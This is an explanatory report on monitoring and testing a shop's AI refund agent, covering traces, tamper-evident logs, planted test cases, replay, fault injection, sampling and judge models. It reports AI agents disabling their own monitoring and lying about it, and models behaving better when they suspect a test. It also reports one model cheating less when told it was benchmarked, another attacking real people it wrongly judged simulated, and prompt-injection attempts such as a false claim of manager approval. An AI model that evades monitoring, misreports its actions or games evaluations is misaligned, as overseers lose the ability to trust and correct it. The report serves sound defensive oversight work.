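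Recording gets harder when several agents share a task. Suppose one agent reads the customer's message, a second applies the rules and a third pays the refund. If the first misreads the purchase date, the other two may do their jobs correctly and still produce a bad refund. To find the cause, the shop needs a trace, which links all the operations in one task and shows which one started which. OpenTelemetry calls each operation a span and has standard types for calling a model, using a tool and invoking another agent. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, adds that each agent should have its own name and that the agent handing over work should record the handover. The shop could then see that the first agent passed on the wrong date.

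The default settings don't record enough for grading, however. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the arguments and results of tool calls are recorded only if developers turn them on. A shop that kept the defaults would know that the agent used the payment tool at 10:03, but not how much it paid. As of April 2026, the standard fields for a tool call also didn't include approvals or the later state of the ledger, so the shop would have to add its own. The format may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August.

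### Logs scattered between companies

The refund's record is spread over at least three organisations: the model's supplier, the shop and the payment company. Rao and colleagues found that scattered logs are a common complaint. Their publication for NIST, from March 2026, draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories by what people want to know:

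- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended
- **Operations:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- **Human factors:** whether the system is transparent to people and its output is good
- **Security:** whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and other rules
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it benefits people more widely

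Refund records help most in testing the agent's functionality, security and compliance. They contain little about whether customers understood the agent's messages and almost nothing about wider effects.

Workshop participants also said that a model's developer often doesn't know how customers use it unless the customers tell them, and that customers can't see what outside applications do with their data. Privacy commitments can prevent either side from sharing logs. In the shop's case, the supplier can't see the ledger and the shop can't see inside the model, so neither can investigate every fault alone.

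The shop can't rely on its supplier's monitoring for this record either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. When the monitor blocks a task, customers should preserve the request numbers, tool calls and their own application records. Depending on how a customer connects to the model, OpenAI may be able to stop a conversation automatically or may only send an alert. It doesn't apply this monitoring to requests through its Chat Completions interface.

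Rao and colleagues also report a lack of trusted standards and validated methods. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The correct answers needed to check an agent's work are often late, expensive or unavailable. The publication collects opinions and published examples, so it shows what practitioners find difficult rather than how often monitoring fails. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, but OpenTelemetry's conventions were still unfinished a year later, which suggests that the complaint about standards still holds.

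### How much to keep, and for how long

OpenTelemetry does not record message text by default because it is often large and sensitive. Developers can choose to record it in the trace, which suits testing environments. For live systems with sensitive data or high volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace.

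The size of the refund agent's records hardly matters. If a full record takes 50 kilobytes, 10,000 a day add up to about 180 gigabytes a year. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year's records costs less than $4 a month. Including two 2-megabyte photos with every request would raise this to about $300 a month, as much as two days of grading at 100 requests a day.

The larger drawback is the risk to privacy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may contain the full task and personal data that the agent retrieved, so it is a valuable target for attackers. The shop could reduce the risk by keeping full records for a random 5% of requests, or 500 a day, which is plenty for grading 100. But if a fault caused 200 bad refunds a day, the shop could fully reconstruct only about ten of them. If a particular customer complained, the shop would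 probably no longer have the message. Keeping full records only for runs that ended in an error would be worse, because it would miss cases like the kettle refund, which appeared to succeed.

A better compromise is to record every request in full and delete the records in stages. Amounts, tool calls and version numbers reveal little about a customer, so the shop can keep them longer. It can restrict messages and photos to graders and investigators, and delete them once they are no longer needed. If customers can dispute a refund for 120 days, deleting messages after 30 is too soon. The shop can mask card numbers immediately because the refund rules don't depend on them, but graders need to see the purchase date. Privacy law may shorten these periods.

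### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Most agents log to a simple file, which malicious tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and storing the log where entries can be added but not changed, or where any tampering can be detected.

A common way to reveal tampering is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if the data changes. The recorder computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

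hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)

If someone later deletes the first kettle payment from the log, the hashes after it no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, or delete the most recent entries. The shop should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a place that nobody with access to the log can change. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this, but an account at a separate company would probably be enough for refunds. The shop can log a hash of each customer message instead of the message itself, so that it can delete messages without breaking the chain.

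A hash chain can't reveal events that the recorder never captured, and agents have turned monitoring off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened or removed safety monitoring during routine coding jobs. One of the agents then falsely told its user that it hadn't. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers "benign" over-persistence a possible cause but has no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) adds that nothing stopped either run automatically, and that OpenAI has seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring off.

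An agent without permission to change the monitoring can't switch it off for any reason, so the shop can protect itself without settling the question of motive. The refund agent has no tool for editing software, but the shop may also use a coding agent to maintain the refund system, and that agent might remove the recorder during an ordinary update. The recorder should therefore run under an account that neither agent can use, and a person should approve every change to it. Any program an agent launches should be monitored automatically. Zorz reports that OpenAI plans a similar measure for its own systems and will automatically end workloads with inadequate monitoring.

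Permissions can be set up wrongly, so a missing signal must also raise an alarm. A screen with no warnings looks the same whether the agent is doing well or the monitor is off. The recorder can send a signal every minute, even when it has nothing to record, and a separate system can alert someone when the signals stop. Numbering the requests in order reveals missing records. Comparing the run records with the ledger is another check. If the ledger contains 7,003 payments and the run records account for 7,000, the agent or someone else made three payments that were not recorded. A regular signal shows only that the monitor is running, so the shop has to test separately whether the monitor still detects faults.

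For payments, the shop can go further and build the payment tool to log each refund before paying it and to block the payment if logging fails. A log outage would then stop all refunds, but a delayed refund is easier to put right than a payment nobody knows about. Order lookups change nothing, so the agent can continue with those while someone repairs the log.

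## Placing test cases in live operation

The shop can avoid some of the work of grading run records by deciding the right outcome of a request before sending it to the agent. It can send simple probes on a schedule, plant artificial cases among the real ones, replay old requests, break one of the agent's tools on purpose, or put false instructions in a customer's message.

### Scheduled probes

A probe is a simple request with a known answer that the shop repeatedly sends to the live agent. The shop might write six probes, including an obvious refund, an obvious refusal and a $300 request that needs a person's approval. If it sends one every ten minutes, each probe runs once an hour, for a total of 144 runs a day. Software compares the results with the expected ones, so a person only has to read them when a probe fails.

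The practice comes from software operations. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use programs that send requests to a live service from outside and check the replies. Their 2016 book, *Site Reliability Engineering*, points out that measurements taken inside a service can't count requests that never reach it. It also separates test requests that are safe to repeat on a live system from those that aren't. For a shop's AI agent, a refund request for a five-year-old order is safe to repeat as long as the agent refuses it, but a request that ends in a payment is safe only if the shop can reverse the payment.

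Probes are easy and familiar, so the agent can pass all six while mishandling gift vouchers. If the shop's software stores answers to repeated questions, a probe may get a stored answer without reaching the model. Rule changes cause false alarms. If the shop extends returns to 60 days for the holidays, the agent will fail a probe that requires it to refuse a return on day 45, even though accepting the return is now correct.

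### Three faults that Anthropic's tests missed

Probes have to run on the live system because some faults occur only there. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, explains why the company took so long to find them.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put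 Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third began at about the same time and sometimes made the software drop the most likely next word. Anthropic does not say what share of requests the second and third faults affected.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish this from the normal variation in feedback and only opened an investigation late in the month. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

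Anthropic was already running benchmarks and safety evaluations, checking outputs by hand, and releasing changes to a small group first. But Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so the evaluations missed problems that users noticed. The evaluations were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The third fault could affect a prompt on one request but not the next. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred.

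Anthropic responded by writing evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and it decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It gives the routing fault as an example of what continuous evaluation should catch. A test on a separate, correctly configured server would never have caught that fault. Anthropic says it still needs user reports, which helped it isolate the causes.

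The shop can estimate how likely its probes are to catch a fault. If a fault spoils a share q of requests at random, the chance that at least one of n probes fails is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 144 probes a day, a fault that spoils 0.8% of requests has a 69% chance of showing up within a day, and one that spoils 16% has a 96% chance of showing up within three hours. These figures assume that every misrouted request ends in a wrong refund. If the agent recovers from nine in ten misrouted requests, a day of probes has only an 11% chance of catching the smaller fault. Anthropic's routing tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so each probe should open a new conversation. Otherwise the probes might all go to the same healthy server.

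Behaviour drifts at other companies too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked misbehaviour by OpenAI's models from August 2025 to March 2026. The rate often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this, but a company that tested only new models would miss the variation whatever its cause.

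### Planted cases

Planted cases test the agent's judgement on requests that look real, whereas probes mostly check that the service works. The shop writes many different cases and submits them at irregular times through the same web form as real requests. Online services have long run similar tests, called synthetic transactions, in which a program signs in as an invented customer and buys something.

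The most informative test cases come in pairs, one on each side of a rule's cutoff. A shop that accepts returns for 30 days, for example, can plant one refund request made on day 30, which the agent should approve, and another made on day 31, which it should refuse. If the shop planted only requests that the agent should refuse, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

A planted case can mislead the shop if its answer key is wrong. Staff may misread a rule, or write a request with two defensible outcomes, and then "correct" an agent that was right. The shop also has to clean up after each case, because the agent's tools really do send money and messages. A planted refund might go like this:

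1. A member of staff writes the request. An invented customer bought two mugs at $18 each, which arrived on 24 May. On 3 June the customer writes that one was broken, and attaches a photo. The rules pay for the damaged item only.
2. A colleague works out the right outcome from the rules, without seeing the first person's answer. If the two disagree, the shop clarifies the rule before it uses the case.
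3. The shop opens a test account and buys the mugs with a company card, so that any refund comes back to the shop. It enters the account in a register of tests that the agent can't read. The warehouse system records a delivery, but nobody sends any mugs.
4. Before the request goes in, staff write down the expected final state: one payment of $18 to the company card, one message to the customer giving that amount, and no change to any other order.
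5. The request goes in through the ordinary form. Suppose the agent refunds $36.
6. Software reads the ledger soon afterwards, and again once payments have settled. It finds $36 where it expected $18 and marks the case as failed. The shop keeps the run record so that someone can look for the cause.
7. A program separate from the agent reverses the side effects. It books the $36 as the shop's own money, cancels any replacement mug, removes any loyalty points, and withdraws any claim that the shop's systems sent to the supplier. It then checks that each reversal worked.
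8. Business reports leave out every account in the register. The accountants keep the entries, labelled as tests, because the purchase and the refund also appear on the bank statement.

The last step is easy to neglect because twenty planted cases a day make up only 0.2% of the agent's requests. But if real customers report five broken mugs a month, one planted report raises that count by a fifth, and the shop may wrongly blame a supplier.

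### Replaying past requests

Replay runs old requests through the current version of the agent. The shop picks requests whose correct outcomes it knows, usually because someone has graded them, and gives the agent simulated tools so that no money moves. A shadow run has no effects either, but it uses new requests. Replay is most useful just before a new model or prompt takes over, when the shop can run 2,000 old requests overnight and see which results change.

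The simulated tools should return each order as it appears in the run record. If the agent looked up the kettle order today, it would find two refunds and rightly refuse a third. The shop also has to regrade old requests when a new rule changes the correct outcome.

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how a new model will behave. It introduced the method in December 2025 as "production evaluations". Williams and colleagues report a larger trial with about 1.3 million conversations. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

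Replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when a kind of misbehaviour later became at least 1.5 times more or less common in real use. OpenAI also has a set of difficult prompts, drawn from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, replay got the direction right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to chance. Predicting actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as for the previous model.

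The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, reached users with this fault, which replay would have revealed before release. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and live systems rather than to changes in what users asked.

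Tools are the hardest part to reproduce. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's internal coding agents, a language model simulated the tools. A second model compared a real ending with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it had been, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Simulating tools should be easier for the shop, since an order lookup is much simpler to imitate than a whole codebase.

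The shop should add every failure it discovers to its replay set. After incidents led OpenAI to pause internal use of a model built for long tasks, it turned the failures into tests and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. But replay can't include requests that nobody has made yet, and it will usually miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a replay of 1 million.

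### Deliberate faults

Some failures appear only when another system breaks, so the shop has to cause such breakdowns on purpose. This method comes from chaos engineering, which Netflix popularised around 2011 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's live servers at random. Engineers state what should stay normal, cause a limited fault, and check whether it does.

| Fault the shop causes | What the agent should do | Failure to look for |
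|---|---|---|
| The payment goes through but the reply never arrives | Check the ledger before trying again | It pays twice |
| The order lookup returns nothing | Pass the request to staff | It invents a purchase date |
| The order lookup returns another customer's order | Notice the mismatch and stop | It refunds the wrong order or reveals personal details |
| The payment service is down for an hour | Tell the customer that the refund is delayed | It reports the refund as paid |

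Agents need these tests more than ordinary software does, because they improvise when a tool fails. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

The shop can create the fault in the gateway between the agent and its tools, and limit it to test accounts so that real customers never encounter it. The fault should end by itself after a set time, and someone should be able to end it sooner. Invented faults tend to be simpler than real ones, which is one weakness of the method. An overloaded payment service may answer slowly, lose one reply in fifty and send another twice, all within the same hour.

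### False instructions

The refund agent reads whatever customers write, and some customers will try to give it orders, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A message might claim that a manager has already approved double the usual refund. The agent should treat this as a customer's claim and apply the rules.

In an authorised attempt, the shop's staff or a hired security team send messages like this from test accounts. They check what the agent paid, which tools it used, and whether it revealed anything about other customers. They also send the same request without the false instruction. If the agent gets both versions wrong, it probably has a problem with the rule itself.

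Someone responsible should approve the attempt in writing beforehand, and the approval should list the accounts, dates and limits it covers. Whoever is on duty needs a way to tell the test from a real attack. The payment tool's $200 limit stays on throughout. A pass shows only that the agent resisted the wording the team tried. People who want money will keep trying new wordings, so these cases go out of date faster than the others.

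### How many cases to run and when to replace them

For an agent with 10,000 requests a day, the shop could start with this schedule and adjust it:

| Test | How many | When to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled probes | 144 a day | When the rules or tools change |
| Planted cases | 20 a day, covering 40 kinds of request | New names and items each time; ten new cases a month |
| Replayed requests | 200 a night, and 2,000 before each new version | Add new failures every week |
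| Deliberate faults | 10 a week | When a tool changes or a new kind of fault occurs |
| False instructions | 20 a week | New wording every week |

If the shop plants 20 test cases a day, spread evenly over 40 kinds of request, it tests each kind every two days. If the agent suddenly starts getting one kind wrong every time, the shop will find out after one day on average, or after three days if the agent gets that kind wrong only half the time. If 50 customers a day ask for late returns and the agent starts paying all of them $50, each day of waiting costs the shop $2,500. The shop should therefore plant late returns more often than kinds of request where a fault would cost less.

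The shop chooses the mix of planted cases, so the failure rate on them can differ from the failure rate on real work. An agent that always fails one of the 40 kinds gets 2.5% of planted cases wrong if all kinds are planted equally often. If that kind makes up 0.5% of real requests, the fault adds only 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate on real work.

Replacing ten cases a month would renew 30 of the 40 every three months. If each takes an hour to write and check, this costs $300 a month. The other ten should stay longer, because if every case changed, a worse score might only mean the new cases were harder. The shop should also retire any case that someone has copied into the agent's instructions as an example, since the agent could then pass by following the example.

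### When the agent can tell a test from real work

The main objection to all these tests is that an agent may recognise them and behave differently. Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of real requests wrong. It recognises 80% of the planted cases and, being more careful with those, gets only 0.1% of them wrong. The shop would then measure

share recognised × failure rate when recognised + share not recognised × real failure rate

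or 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%. That is almost exactly the agent's normal 0.5%, so nobody would notice the 150 extra bad refunds a day.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

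The 96% figure is hard to interpret without a matching figure for real work. A model that raised the possibility of being tested just as often with real users would be unable to tell tests from real work, so its test results might still represent its normal behaviour. A model can also consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models did. The company says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). To look for unspoken suspicion, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. It linked signs of test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure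 the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because nobody can correct a test result for an effect of unknown size and direction.

Anthropic has been more reassuring about Sonnet 5, a less capable model, saying that it appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal activity, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Even so, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test recognition may be more common than the company believes. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that test recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

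In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then repeated it with an added sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and tried the sentence in only one artificial environment.

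A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For the shop, a wrong refund in a planted case therefore counts as a failure even if the run record shows that the agent took the request for a test.

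### Building tests from real traffic

Many of the tests that models recognise are obviously tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

Replayed conversations looked much more like real use. The researchers used two other measures: how often the model's reasoning stated that it was in an alignment test, and how often the model reasoned about the oversight process. On all three measures, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. Traditional tests differed far more. For example, reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of alignment evaluations.

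This is good evidence for building tests from real traffic. The shop could base the broken-mug case on a real complaint, changing the name, item and dates. But the comparison covers only one model, and two of the three measures rely on the model's written reasoning, so they can't detect suspicion the model doesn't write down. Written reasoning may also become less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

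If the refund agent mistook the same 5.38% of real requests for tests, it would wrongly suspect about 540 a day. Even if it also recognised all 20 planted cases, only about one in 28 of the requests it suspected would be a test. If it took more care whenever it suspected a test, it would therefore take more care with hundreds of real customers. This would reduce the harm a little, but the planted cases would still make the agent look better than it is.

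The shop can check how recognisable its own test cases are. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well a model recognises tests by showing it 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking in differently worded questions which kind each one is. The evaluation transcripts come from the model being tested, because another model's logs wouldn't reflect its behaviour. The shop could do the same with 100 planted requests and 100 real ones. If the model can tell them apart when asked, it still may not notice the difference while handling refunds, but the shop should rely less on the planted requests until it has rewritten them.

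### Comparing planted cases with real ones

Recognition matters less if it doesn't change what the agent does, and the shop can test this directly. As peralice did, it can send matched pairs of planted requests, where one request in each pair states that it is a test. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If the labelled and unlabelled requests get the same results, the agent probably behaves consistently, at least for refunds. If the labelled requests get better results, the shop knows roughly how much recognition could inflate the agent's test results.

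It is more important to compare the agent's results on planted cases with its results on real work. Suppose that over a month the agent makes no mistakes on 60 planted late returns, but graders find six mistakes in 60 real ones, a failure rate of 10%. If the agent also failed 10% of planted cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Either the agent recognises the planted cases or they are easier than real ones, and either way the shop should stop using them to measure how well the agent handles late returns.

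Finding no gap is much weaker evidence. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 60 cases would contain no failures about 74% of the time, so both groups could easily show no failures whether or not the agent recognised the tests. When the two groups' results disagree, the real cases are the better guide, because the shop chooses which ones to grade only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't know which requests to be more careful with.

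## Grading a sample of the agent's real work

Planted cases test the agent on requests that staff thought of, in proportions that staff chose. To learn how often the agent gets its actual work wrong, the shop has to grade a random sample of that work. If it graded only complaints and suspicious-looking cases, it would miss overpayments like the kettle refund.

The shop should draw its sample from the list of requests that reached its web form, not from the agent's run records. Those records omit runs that crashed without leaving a trace, which may well be failures. A request that is hard to grade has to stay in the sample, because swapping it for an easier one would probably make the agent look better than it is.

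### Choosing which requests to grade

Simple random sampling gives each of the day's 10,000 requests the same chance of selection. The share of failures in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, meaning it is right on average, though any one day's figure may be too high or too low. The drawback is that the sample catches few failures when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, grading 100 requests a day finds an average of one failure every two days.

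Stratified sampling divides the requests into groups and draws a set number from each. Risk-weighted sampling draws more heavily where failures are more likely or more harmful. Suppose 500 of the day's requests are risky, such as late returns and voucher purchases, and the agent gets 4% of them wrong, which is 20 failures. It gets 0.32% of the other 9,500 wrong, which is about 30 failures.

| How the shop draws 100 requests | Risky | Ordinary | Failures found per day | Grades needed to match the precision of 100 simple random ones |
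|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 5 | About 95 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Stratified, in proportion to group size | 5 | 95 | 0.5 | 99 |
| Risk-weighted, for the most precise estimate | 16 | 84 | 0.9 | 80 |
| Risk-weighted, half from each group | 50 | 50 | 2.2 | 118 |

The third row uses Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. Taking half the sample from each group finds over four times as many failures as simple random sampling, but it measures the overall failure rate less precisely because only 50 grades cover 95% of the work.

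A risk-weighted sample needs reweighting. In the half-and-half design, the raw share of failures is about 2.2%, more than four times the true rate. To correct this, the shop divides each failure by the chance that its request had of selection:

estimated failure rate = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the failures found / total number of requests

A risky request has a 50 in 500 chance of being graded, so each risky failure counts as 10. An ordinary request has a 50 in 9,500 chance, so each ordinary failure counts as 190. If a month's sample contains 60 risky failures and 5 ordinary ones, the estimated failure rate is (60 × 10 + 5 × 190) / 300,000, or 0.52%.

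This works only if the shop sets every request's chance of selection in advance and makes none of them zero. If it never grades ordinary requests, weighting cannot reveal their failures. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends a minimum chance for every case and a first round of random grading to learn where failures are common. In the paper's simulations, giving every case the same chance produced a variance only 7.7% above that of the ideal allocation. The shop can therefore start with simple random sampling and add risk weights once it knows which groups differ sharply.

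### How a person sets the grade

If the shop asks graders whether the agent handled a request well, some will mark it down for a curt message and others won't. The shop should ask separate yes-or-no questions instead. Did this customer place the order? Do the rules allow a refund for this item on this date? Does the ledger show a single payment of the right amount? Is everything in the agent's message true? Did the agent do anything it had no reason to do?

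Graders should answer the questions about the rules before they see the agent's decision, so that the decision doesn't influence their answers. They should use records the agent didn't write where they can. For example, the carrier's tracking shows when a parcel arrived, and the ledger shows what the shop paid.

Some cases need two independent graders, because people make mistakes too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use visual tools, three experts each graded the same 100 runs. They had the same information as the judge model but couldn't see its verdicts. By contrast, the grading form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed graders the judge's verdict, which, according to the paper, pulls people towards agreeing with it.

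The percentage of cases on which two graders agree is a poor measure when failures are rare. Suppose each grader finds 5 failures in 1,000 requests, but they pick entirely different ones. They still agree on 990 requests, or 99%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the two graders above. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people graded 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, so kappa was 0.61. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

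False failures distort the estimate more than missed failures do. If a grader wrongly fails 1 in 100 correctly handled requests, a true failure rate of 0.5% looks like 1.5%. A second person should therefore check every recorded failure. They should also spend an hour regrading a random 20 of the day's passes to catch missed failures.

### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

Some errors can't be detected by the next day. The agent may refund a lamp reported as broken that turns out to work when it reaches the warehouse, or a bank may reverse a payment after a dispute. The shop should give each sampled request a provisional grade at once and a final grade when the last of this evidence is due. If customers have 120 days to dispute a refund, a request made on 1 March gets its final grade at the end of June.

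The shop should compare failure rates only between samples that have had the same amount of time for evidence to arrive. If next-day grading finds failures in 0.3% of requests and later evidence reveals another 0.2%, yesterday's sample will look better than March's even though the agent hasn't improved. Late evidence is also more likely to expose a wrongly approved refund than a wrongly refused one. When the agent refuses a refund, the customer may never send the item back, so the warehouse can't inspect it and show that the refusal was wrong.

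### What a judge model gets wrong

People can grade 100 requests a day for $150, while a judge model can grade all 10,000. Its errors depend on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct cases that it passes. Suppose the refund agent's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and the true failure rate is 0.5%:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
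|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Requests handled correctly | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 98% of requests, but five out of six flags are false alarms. If the shop used the share of requests flagged as the failure rate, it would report 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate.

What the judge reads matters as much as which model it is. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on a simulated refund desk. The test used 100 correct runs and 300 copies, each with one fault inserted by the software, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final message was the same as in the correct version. A judge that read only the request and the final message could not tell these runs from the correct versions. It flagged 34–76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault,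 and flagged the correct versions just as often.

When Mohammadi gave the same model the full record and told it to check each step, the model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at noticing promises the agent had invented in its message, always catching one of the four and almost never the other three. A smaller model flagged 99% of the faults but also every correct run, so sensitivity means little without the false alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would mean 358 false alarms a day for the shop.

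A judge can detect a failure without the surrounding software acting on it. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent with a built-in judge. In one batch of 100 conversations, its quality gate flagged nothing, while human review found 23 defects. Yet in a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice, and the gate didn't use those scores. The conversations came from a generator that favoured difficult situations, and a single analyst reviewed the batch of 100, so the detection rate may not apply elsewhere. The shop can avoid the same mistake by giving the judge the same questions as the human graders and checking that someone is told when it answers "no".

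### How judges compare with experts

In Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues' *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts graded 1,302 runs by agents using websites. Of the runs that the best of 12 AI judges called successful, the experts graded about 30% as failures. One judge's warnings about harmful side effects were right only about 7% of the time. On a subset graded by two experts, the experts agreed 89.3% of the time.

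Later results are better. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared LLM judges' grades with human grades for 931 runs by phone agents. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, depending on the model and the method. Pairs of human graders agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. A simple judge that looked at up to 48 screenshots did about as well as more elaborate ones. Judges also differed in strictness. Among the runs that nearly every method got wrong, judges built on GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successes, while those built on a Qwen model mostly accepted failures.

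Itemised criteria may help a judge agree with people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge that used them agreed with people on 97% of 100 phone-agent runs, with a kappa of 0.94. But *iOSWorld* (2026) also used itemised criteria for phone agents and measured kappas of only 0.49 and 0.60 on runs by two further model families.

None of these figures carries over directly to refunds. Nearly half of Wang and colleagues' runs failed, compared with 1 in 200 for the refund agent. On the refund agent's work, a judge that is 91% accurate on both failures and successes would each day catch about 45 real failures and raise about 900 false alarms.

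#### Preference for the judge's own family

Judges may favour work by their own model or by related ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compared answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some weaker Claude models, and the opposite bias in a small Llama model.

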